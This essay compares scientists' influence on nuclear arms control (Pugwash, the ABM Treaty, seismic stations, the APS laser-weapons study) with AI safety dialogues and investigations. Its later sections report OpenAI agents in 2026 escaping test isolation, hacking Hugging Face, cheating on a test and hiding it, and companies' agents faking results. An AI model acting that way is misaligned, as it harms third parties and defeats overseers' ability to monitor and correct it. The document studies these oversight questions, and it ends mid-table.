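The best-known claim of this kind concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The treaty banned nationwide defences against nuclear missiles but let each country keep two small systems, one around its capital and one around a missile field. In 1974 the two governments cut the limit to one system each. Supporters of the claim say that American scientists convinced Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences that missile defences were dangerous, and that the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders.

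### Two theories of how experts persuade states

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas introduced a special issue of *International Organization* on "epistemic communities". These are networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of what counts as knowledge, and a policy they want governments to adopt. The American and Soviet seismologists of 1959 were not an epistemic community, because they could not agree on which readings to count.

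Adler (1992) applied the idea to nuclear arms control in *The emergence of cooperation*, published in the same issue. No government had experience of a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had to base their expectations on experts' theories and models. American experts developed the theory of arms control, the US government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. This counts as influence only if Soviet leaders came to believe the theory, or at least acted on it, rather than just repeating it to please the Americans.

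Adler concedes that the American community was a collection of factions, united mainly against intellectual and policy rivals. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial*, also accept that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped create. This makes the theory more believable but harder to refute, since its defenders can always attribute a failure to a lack of state backing.

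Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* concentrates on the Soviet side. A few people made Soviet security policy and outsiders could rarely reach them, but once persuaded, they could act quickly and overrule opponents. In the United States, scientists had many more ways to reach policymakers, but also many more competitors. The argument assumes that some Soviet scientists could get top leaders to listen, that those leaders lacked good information from other sources, and that they had no other decisive reason to do what the scientists wanted.

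It is plausible but not obvious that scientists had access to leaders. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) finds that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to the Soviet leadership. The Physics Today review of *Unarmed Forces* says that institutions in both countries tended to dismiss scientists campaigning for peace as "amateurs". Both could be true if leaders ignored most scientists but listened to the few who had built their weapons.

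### Why American scientists opposed missile defence

Some American physicists had earlier supported defences. In the early 1950s a group that included at least twenty recruits from MIT concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start promptly. Many changed their minds because of long-range missiles, which are much harder to stop. Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, directed the staff of a large government study of the problem in 1957. According to Adler, the study convinced him that no defence effort, however large, could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war.

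Wiesner and others also came to think that trying to defend against missiles would speed up the arms race, because the simplest answer to a defence is to build enough warheads to overwhelm it. This soon happened when the United States developed missiles that carried several warheads each, partly to get through the defence that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

The other danger was that defences might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. Suppose that two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles and a defence that can stop 200. If one country strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's missiles, its defence can stop the remaining 200. Without a defence, those 200 warheads would land, and that prospect should deter the attack. Each government can work this out and knows that the other can too, so in a crisis both have a reason to strike before the other does.

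The argument works only for a government that relies on deterrence. In the early 1960s the Soviet armed forces still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. They therefore saw a defence that could stop the few surviving American missiles as an advantage. So American scientists had to convince their Soviet colleagues that the purpose of nuclear weapons was deterrence.

### How the argument reached Soviet scientists

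Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, tests Evangelista's account step by step and finds the evidence strongest for this step. Sources differ on what the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation thought, but he seems to have been deeply sceptical that January and more sympathetic later in the year. Two Americans who met him both times thought informal meetings in between had changed his mind.

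In *Arms control physics*, von Hippel (1989) also describes 1964 talks in which the Americans proposed a treaty to limit defences. The Soviet scientists involved included Lev Artsimovich, who ran the country's nuclear fusion research.

Much of the persuasion took place outside the main conferences. The Harvard chemist Paul Doty organised a smaller offshoot of Pugwash, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, where the same people could continue the argument in private. Before the first Pugwash conference in 1957, American and Soviet scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear policy, so the conferences made these later contacts possible. The Americans brought the idea itself with them, and Rani finds no sign that Pugwash generated new policy ideas in this case.

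Soviet scientists later confirmed that they had been persuaded, but they remembered a different date. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, in Physics Today, describes a letter in which a committee of Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior colleagues in the late 1960s. The American debate had become much more public by then, so a Soviet physicist could have read the same arguments without attending a meeting.

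### From Kosygin's refusal to the treaty

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence, argued there that limiting missile defences would help both countries. Kosygin rejected the argument. By McNamara's account, he grew angry and replied that defence was moral and offence immoral. More than three years after the Udaipur conference, the Soviet scientists had either not reached Kosygin or not convinced him.

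Soviet policy changed within a year. On 27 June 1968 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on offensive and defensive missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969.

Evangelista's account looks most promising for the year between Glassboro and Gromyko's speech. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting defences while a Soviet military official argued against it, and political leaders noticed the disagreement. Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's group that December. One Soviet participant in Pugwash was a KGB agent, who could have reported directly to Soviet leaders.

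The timing also fits a simpler explanation. In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence of its own, and on 24 June 1968, three days before Gromyko spoke, the Senate voted to go ahead with funding. Soviet leaders may have wanted to stop the American system without being persuaded by any theory.

Few documents help to decide between these explanations. Evangelista found a draft report from September 1972 in the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant in Pugwash. Millionshchikov valued the meetings because people who knew the problems could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible for them. He credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on biological weapons. The report shows that a senior insider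 thought this unofficial route to government existed. But Millionshchikov was reporting to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences on fifteen years of his own movement's work, and he claimed a share in nearly every major arms control agreement of the period.

According to notes of a 1994 interview, published by Russian Peace and Democracy as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed directly to leaders, but points out that Soviet secrecy would have hidden such appeals.

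The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, came to the same view without ever attending a Pugwash conference. In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, he wrote to the Soviet leadership urging it to accept the American proposal to limit missile defences. His letter shows that American writings and a weapons scientist's own knowledge could be enough to persuade him. However, Sakharov was unusually independent, and most Soviet scientists may have needed to hear the argument from people they trusted.

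### Would the Soviet Union have agreed anyway?

Soviet leaders had several other reasons to limit missile defences, including cost. The Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one, and Khrushchev had complained in 1960 that missiles "are not cucumbers", since nobody can eat them. Cost might explain why Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms agreement, but it does not explain why they gave up defences while continuing to build expensive offensive missiles.

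The explanation based on strategic parity has a similar weakness. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had passed the American total of 1,054 intercontinental missiles. It could now negotiate as an equal, and an American missile defence would have threatened that new parity. Parity helps explain why both governments were ready to bargain around 1970 and not in 1964. It explains less clearly why the Soviet Union would accept tight limits on its own defences.

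Technical failure best explains why the Soviet government chose to limit missile defences. The system around Moscow was disappointing, and by 1972 the government was fairly pessimistic about building a better one soon. A leader who believes that a weapon will never work loses little by banning it, and the ban also restricts a richer rival who might one day succeed.

Rani considers two accounts about equally likely. In one, all the technical advisers had given up on missile defence, so the leaders would have signed without any theory of stability. In the other, which Evangelista favours, some advisers were still optimistic, and the scientists' warnings were decisive. So there is at most about an even chance that Pugwash was necessary. The chance falls further because Soviet leaders could have learned the theory from American officials, as Kosygin did at Glassboro. Soviet diplomats used the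 language of stability in the talks, but they may have done so to make bargaining easier.

A reader of the study objected that even odds hardly justify calling Pugwash a "big win". This seems right about the treaty itself, since the chance that it depended on Pugwash is somewhat below even. Pugwash very probably did change the minds of some Soviet scientists, and it probably made the American position more familiar in Moscow.

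Many of the American scientists who opposed missile defences also wanted to stop missiles with several warheads, for much the same reasons, and they had the same contacts to call on. But these missiles worked well, the American and Soviet armed forces both wanted them, and the 1972 agreements left them out. The scientists succeeded against missile defences, which governments already doubted. Even this success did little to slow the arms race, as the number of Soviet warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, but it made later negotiations easier.

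### What gave scientists access

The scientists whom officials listened to in this case usually had a supporter in office, had earned a reputation in weapons work, were discreet, and had a decision to advise on.

Having a patron mattered most in Moscow, where Soviet participants in Pugwash could talk to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, whom political leaders respected. At an important meeting on offensive missiles, Keldysh argued for a strategy based on deterrence. On the American side, Doty and Wiesner had taken part in a Harvard-MIT arms control seminar around 1960 with Henry Kissinger, who became Nixon's national security adviser in 1969.

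Weapons work gave scientists knowledge that officials needed and made it harder to dismiss them as naive. Ruina's agency, for example, had paid for research on missile defence. But weapons work did not protect scientists who took their case to the public. After the Second World War, American atomic scientists lobbied Congress for civilian control of nuclear energy, with some success. The FBI and a congressional committee then smeared several of them with selective leaks, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Sakharov's standing was as high as any Soviet scientist's, but the authorities removed him from secret work after his essay on peace and freedom appeared abroad in 1968.

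Experts can do good work that has no effect on policy when officials have no pending decision to give them a reason to listen. In November 2023, twelve people from nine countries met in Rome to discuss how to make nuclear disarmament hard to reverse, according to British Pugwash's *Pugwash Meeting on Irreversibility in the Nuclear Domain*. The organisers gave a summary to the British foreign ministry and hoped the ministry would pass it on to the other four recognised nuclear powers. None of the five was negotiating disarmament at the time.

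Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee success. In January 1967 President Johnson met the past and present White House science advisers and heads of Pentagon research, who told him that a defence against a Soviet attack would not work and that he should not build one. They had the president's attention, the right experience, a private meeting and a pending decision to advise on. Johnson turned down the large system that the military wanted, but under pressure from Congress he approved a smaller one, which McNamara announced in September, officially as a defence against China.

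### The end of the President's Science Advisory Committee

The President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower founded in 1957, shows how quickly scientists can lose access to a president. Its first members included Bethe, Fisk, Wiesner and the former bomb designer Herbert York, so it had as much standing in weapons work as any group in the country. Nixon accepted its members' resignations after his re-election in November 1972 and announced in January 1973 that he was abolishing the committee.

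Nixon had come to see the scientists as opponents. Several current and former committee members had argued publicly against his missile defence plan in 1969, when the Senate split 50–50 on a motion to stop it. Richard Garwin, who had led a confidential review of a supersonic airliner that Nixon supported, testified to Congress against the aircraft in 1970, while still on the committee. Congress cancelled the aircraft's funding the next year. Garwin said he had kept the confidential report out of his testimony, but the White House considered his testimony disloyal.

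The committee therefore lost its patron and its reputation for discretion at about the same time. Its expertise was unchanged, and the government still had many decisions to make because the United States was negotiating a second agreement on long-range weapons. This supports the view that patronage and discretion matter more than the other two conditions. Their effects cannot be separated here, because the scientists' public opposition was one reason the president turned against them.

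The committee's end had other causes too. Many academic scientists opposed the Vietnam War, Nixon wanted a smaller White House staff, and the Defense Department had built up its own analysts since the 1950s. The committee's influence had already been shrinking for years. Its end did not cut off all scientific advice, because Kissinger had been meeting privately with Doty, Garwin and a few other scientists about arms control. These meetings suggest that a personal connection could matter more than a formal committee. Congress restored a science office in the White House in 1976.

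### Unofficial dialogues on AI

The nearest equivalent of Pugwash for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Four computer scientists started it in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five sessions, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

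Each of the later sessions produced a public statement. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or deceiving regulators. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the Venice meeting that September as the most substantive of the first three. Its participants called for international arrangements to report AI incidents and prepare for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group urged governments and researchers to keep AI under human control. In London in 2026, it warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities now limited to states.

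Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts twelve similar unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue for seven years, discusses concerns that China and the United States share about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons.

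The Chinese participants seem to have good access to their government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names Yao and Xue Lan, two participants in the international dialogues, among the leaders of China's AI safety institute. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned a few months later that self-improving AI could escape control, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Chinese officials privately, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports. Evangelista nevertheless questions how far the Soviet precedent applies. It is unclear whether Chinese leaders would follow scientists' advice against the wishes of the security establishment. Contacts between the two countries are also now so common that no single meeting is as special as Pugwash was.

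The experts had no obvious patron in Washington for much of this period. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that senior members of the Trump administration openly mocked AI safety. He links their change of attitude in 2026 to Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming cyberattack abilities. If he is right, American officials changed their minds because of a working system, after three years of expert statements had failed to persuade them.

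### Have the dialogues changed any government text?

By November 2026 the two governments had agreed on several points that experts had raised earlier. Each of these agreements can be explained without crediting the dialogues.

| Government text | Earlier expert statement | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024: humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, earlier in 2024 | The United States had made this its own policy in 2022 |
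| Chinese safety framework, 2026: AI that improves itself or deceives evaluators is a risk | Beijing red lines, March 2024 | AI developers had published evidence of such behaviour |
| Chinese summary of the Trump–Xi summit, September 2026: AI must stay under human control | Shanghai statement, July 2025 | A Chinese ethics code had used almost the same words in 2021 |
| American summary of the same summit: a channel for reporting AI incidents | Venice statement, September 2024 | OpenAI agents had hacked another company's platform in July 2026 |

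The nuclear statement is the best candidate for this kind of influence. The United States already held the position it set out, but China had to be persuaded. Gewirtz recalls that Beijing at first gave the Biden administration's proposals on AI safety a "cold shoulder", then decided that it had little to lose. Chinese experts who had already accepted human control in an unofficial dialogue could have made China easier to persuade. No published document or testimony shows that they did, and Gewirtz credits persistent American officials and China's wish to show leadership.

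The Chinese framework matches the scientists' red lines closely. According to the Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, it also covers models that break out of test environments, but it is only guidance and does not give outside evaluators a right to monitor training. Yao and Xue hold senior advisory positions and quite plausibly influenced the framework, though they may have done so through their work inside the Chinese system rather than their meetings with foreigners. Xue chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethics code two years before the first of the international dialogues. This resembles Adler's account, in which experts first develop an idea at home and their government then takes it abroad.

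Officials can use the same words as researchers without sharing their beliefs. In July 2026 Xi made his first known public remarks about AI escaping human control. DigiChina's *Forum* leaves open whether he meant what AI safety researchers mean. The day before, an essay in the party's main theoretical journal had used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. Historians have the same difficulty with the Soviet diplomats who spoke of strategic stability.

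The incident channel looks more like a reaction to events. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that two months earlier a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The experts had proposed incident reporting in Venice two years before, so officials already had the idea, but the hack gave them a reason to use it.

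The officials conducting the talks also have no visible link to the scientists. China and the United States held the first session as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent's Chinese counterpart that month was He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic policy. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the results as confidence-building measures, since they restrain neither country and include no verification. Tsinghua CISS argues that experts have already discussed many of the technical issues and that the main obstacle is political.

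Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026), so historians cannot yet compare them with the scientists' proposals.

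## Access to evidence held by governments and companies

Experts can have access to decision-makers without access to evidence, or the reverse. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's AI panel, attended a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, but his panel cannot compel companies to hand over records. In 1986 a private American group had seismographs running near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while the US government kept the group's Soviet partners away from the corresponding sites in Nevada.

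Access to evidence matters most when the government or company under examination also holds the data. It can then shape what experts find without putting pressure on any of them, by choosing which records they see. Experts work under roughly four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the experts work from | How the holder of the data can limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Published material only | Research papers, official statements, company reports | By not publishing |
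| Voluntary supply | Records or systems the holder chooses to share | By choosing what to share, and for how long |
| Confidential access with review | Secret material, which the holder looks for in the draft before publication | By deleting passages or delaying release |
| Independent measurement | The experts' own readings | By keeping instruments out or switching them off |

Experts are in the strongest position when they can draw on independent measurements. Fedorov could list unannounced American tests in 1958 because the Soviet Union did not depend on the United States for information.

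### Seismographs near the Soviet test site

On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement to set up three seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site and staff them jointly. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985, but the Reagan administration refused to stop American ones, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban. According to the news report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, the two organisations planned to run the stations for a year and then decide whether to continue. NRDC raised the money privately and expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

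Soviet leaders also wanted the publicity. The first station opened on 9 July. The Communist Party Central Committee's resolution *On building seismic stations* (1986), issued the same day, backed the project and told the party's propaganda department to promote it with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from a station. This helps explain why Moscow let foreigners in, though it has no bearing on whether their readings were right.

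Thomas Cochran, who conceived the project for NRDC, described it in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1987). By the end of August 1986 the scientists had three stations about 200 km from the test site. They began with portable instruments on the surface and later put more sensitive ones in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. NRDC expected the borehole instruments to detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site.

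The stations recorded no Soviet tests because the Soviet Union did not resume testing until 26 February 1987, and from then on it required the scientists to switch off their instruments around each explosion. A military official flew to each station a few days beforehand to see the equipment shut down and sealed, and the scientists then had trouble getting back to restart it. Over the next two months the stations were off about half the time.

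Cochran thought this did little harm, because the stations were meant to show that instruments could detect secret tests, and NRDC now received advance notice of tests that Moscow had never announced before. His view was reasonable, since seismographs in other countries still recorded the announced explosions. But the host could decide when the experts' instruments ran, so the measurements were only partly independent.

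American tests in Nevada turned out to be useful instead. A seismic wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction. Seismologists could therefore estimate how much the rock beneath the Soviet site weakened the waves by comparing how strongly a Nevada test registered near that site and at well-studied stations elsewhere. They needed this estimate for the magnitude correction at the centre of the dispute over the 150 kt limit. Cochran reported that the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

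The scientists also checked a 1986 prediction by three American seismologists that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could detect violations of a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the violator muffled the explosion in a large cavity. The seismologists had assumed that the Soviet Union had quiet sites and rock that carried high-frequency waves well. Preliminary data from Kazakhstan fitted both assumptions. In September 1987 the American and Soviet teams set off three large chemical explosions in the region to find out how sensitive the stations were.

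The American half of the project went worse. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed stations only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the crushed-cable method of measuring yield, a method it wanted the Soviet government to accept. The Soviet side refused. Its seismologists had to choose the Nevada sites from California, using slides, rock samples and maps, during a visit limited to seven days. In February 1987 American seismologists set up temporary instruments at the three sites without their Soviet colleagues.

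The stations' effect in Washington is less clear. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) credits the project with a vote in the House of Representatives on 8 August 1986 to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest tests. Some moderate members apparently took the stations as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. Only one station had been open for a month by then, so Soviet permission for the stations mattered more to these members than any data. The House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate that autumn.

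The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* notes that shortly after Moscow approved the stations, the two governments also agreed in principle to discuss how to verify a test ban. Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект* (2018) claims that the project got the stalled talks moving. The order of events is consistent with this, but Gorbachev wanted a test ban and had already said that verification would be no obstacle, so he had reason to approve the stations and agree to talks anyway. The clearest effect was that after the summer of 1986, nobody could say that the Soviet Union would never admit foreign monitors. The administration kept its policy on testing and went on demanding the cable method, which it eventually got.

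### Physicists with secret data on laser weapons

In March 1983 Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete. His Strategic Defense Initiative was to include directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. That November the American Physical Society, the professional body for physicists, decided to study whether such weapons were feasible.

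The society wanted access to secret data but also a report that anyone could read. A senior Pentagon official encouraged the society, writing that a study could help unite scientific opinion behind the president's aims. The co-chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Some members of the study group worked at weapons laboratories. The group received classified information and much help from government agencies and contractors.

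In Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, the group compared what each device had achieved with what a defence against missiles would need:

| Device | Achieved by 1987 | Further improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times |
| Iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times |
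| Excimer laser (ultraviolet pulses) | About 10 kilojoules a pulse | At least 10,000 times |

Particle beams needed about a hundredfold increase in voltage. For X-ray lasers powered by a nuclear explosion, physicists had yet to confirm many of the basic concepts. The group found too little information to decide whether the weapons were possible. It estimated that even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision.

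The government took almost seven months to review the American Physical Society's report on directed-energy weapons, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. On 25 September 1986 the society's study group submitted more than 800 pages that it considered unclassified to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization. In December the organization replied that it considered about half the report classified. The physicists went through the text with officials paragraph by paragraph, in many places substituting their own calculations or references to published work. The State Department, the Energy Department, the armed services and the defence secretary's office then read it too. In March 1987 the group received a version with so much missing that it refused to accept it. After negotiations the government restored some of the material, and the society released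 the report on 23 April.

The office reviewing the report also ran the programme that the report assessed. It had a legitimate reason to look for secrets, but readers could not tell whether officials had cut a passage because it was secret or because it was embarrassing. The physicists could tell, because they had written the original, and they could refuse to publish a version that no longer supported their conclusions. As a side effect, the review let other scientists check the reasoning wherever the physicists replaced secret data with their own calculations.

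Supporters of missile defence attacked the report at once. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Holmes (1987) argued that the physicists had drawn misleading conclusions about the whole programme from a study of directed-energy weapons alone. The physicists had said they were not reviewing weapons that destroy missiles by hitting them. But the society's own review committee acknowledged in Physics Today's *Postscript* (1987) that the government had begun to favour those weapons for the near term while the study was under way. The report was therefore less relevant to the next decision than it would have been two years earlier.

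Holmes also complained, more fairly, that the physicists had not substantiated their estimate of how long the research would take. Another laser specialist could check whether 10 kilojoules was a ten-thousandth of the energy required, but "a decade or more" was a judgement by people who had seen evidence most readers could not.

Edward Teller accused the society of refusing to publish replies by scientists in the programme alongside the report. Bloembergen rejected the accusation as unjustified. John Hammond, the director of the programme's directed-energy office, was milder in public. He welcomed a vigorous debate and circulated the report with other material as a starting point.

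### What AI companies show to outsiders

Anyone can test a released AI model by using it, but normally only the company can examine its unreleased models, its training data, and the logs of what its AI agents did on its computers. Seismographs can detect nuclear tests from far away, but outsiders have no equivalent for most of this evidence, because an agent that misbehaves inside a company may leave no trace anywhere else.

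Some companies share part of this material voluntarily. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, published a report on agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results. It could not have counted these from published material, and it could not know how many incidents the companies had failed to notice.

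Government institutes test some AI models before public release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They published results on the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and cautioned that they had limited time and resources. Companies took part voluntarily, so they could decide which version of a model to provide and how long before release to provide it.

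A test just before release can also come too late or miss the relevant model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was still training and testing them internally. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had not released and has since withdrawn from use.

The international panels have less access to evidence than the institutes do. Neither the UN panel nor the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* can compel a company to provide information, whereas the EU's scientific panel can ask the European Commission to demand it. The UN panel depends on what companies publish and on investigators to whom companies have given access.

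### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to study the breach, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. The agents' unauthorised activity had begun earlier, in May. OpenAI could remove information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

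The investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. They had too little time to read the more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI to analyse much of the material. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that one of the models they used had itself taken part in the incident. Hjalmar Wijk of METR found the AI analysis "very credulous" about the reasons the agents gave for their actions.

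The researchers also had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95 per cent of the agents. They could study what it had written and done, but not run it again under different conditions. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thought the investigation had arguably missed the most important part, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent for the industry. It also published its own, less detailed report on the full two months. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company admitted an internal team had seen agents reach the open internet in late May, and that early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The admission is more believable because it was embarrassing, but outsiders cannot check how complete the company's report is.

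### The UN panel's first thematic brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, less than four weeks after the researchers' report. The brief lists its sources as disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, the METR investigation and wider research. This is the first arrangement, in which the panel uses only published material, although some of that material came from people with better access than the panel had.

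The panel concluded that agents had pursued the goal of cheating on a test, which their developers never gave them, and had tried to hide it. It found that greater ability can help such systems find loopholes and conceal what they do. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that several layers of protection failed at once, including the isolation of the test network and the monitoring of the agents. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and warned that stopping these agents did not show that humans could control more capable ones. It described safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but recommended none of them.

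The evidence for what the agents did is fairly strong. Hugging Face could describe the attack on its own systems without relying on OpenAI, so its disclosures are the closest equivalent in this case to independent seismic data on a nuclear test. But Hugging Face could observe only what reached its systems, and the panel had to rely on OpenAI and its three visitors for the rest.

Less is known about why the agents did it. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but considered it a more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Other research may support this, but to establish that this happened with these agents, somebody would have to examine how OpenAI trained the unreleased model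 and run the model under varied conditions. METR wants outside investigators to have this access after serious incidents.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN's AI panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would rather hold companies legally liable than debate a contested risk of catastrophe. The panel did discuss liability, but pointed to difficulties such as proving what caused the harm.

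They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of its intentions, since a language model produces whatever text is plausible in context. The panel relied partly on such text. According to Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), it observed that the agents had written, before acting, that their actions were unauthorised. Wijk's experience with credulous AI analysis is a reason to take the warning seriously. The finding of concealment is better supported, because the logs also record what the agents did.

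The companies said less about the brief itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, OpenAI's chief executive spoke to the Council two days after the brief appeared, called for global standards and said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the panel, urged scientists on the day of publication to separate what they know from what they don't, and called "investing in fear" unhelpful. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* shows that she was answering a question about other people's predictions of human extinction. She did not dispute the panel's findings. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, complained separately about the panel's links to people who had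 funded OpenAI and Anthropic.

dpa-AFX reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the brief and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it. The panel published the brief as an advance version that could still be revised, so companies could supply more evidence but were not obliged to.

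## Mandates of scientific bodies for chemical, biological and nuclear treaties

A mandate sets out which questions a body may answer, for whom, in what form and by when. Governments usually write it before the experts start work, so they can rule out some conclusions. In 1976, for example, they let the Group of Scientific Experts estimate what seismographs could detect but not judge whether that was good enough for a treaty.

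Five points in a mandate largely determine what a scientific body can achieve: the question put to it, who may start an inquiry, who appoints the members, whether it may make recommendations, and who must respond. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent Scientific Advisory Board, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has never had one. A temporary group of government experts, VEREX, did study how to verify compliance with the BWC. Two newer bodies work on nuclear weapons.

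| Body | Question | Who may start an inquiry | Who appoints members | May it recommend? | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons board | What does new science mean for the treaty? | The Director-General or the board | The Director-General, after consulting states | Yes | The Director-General |
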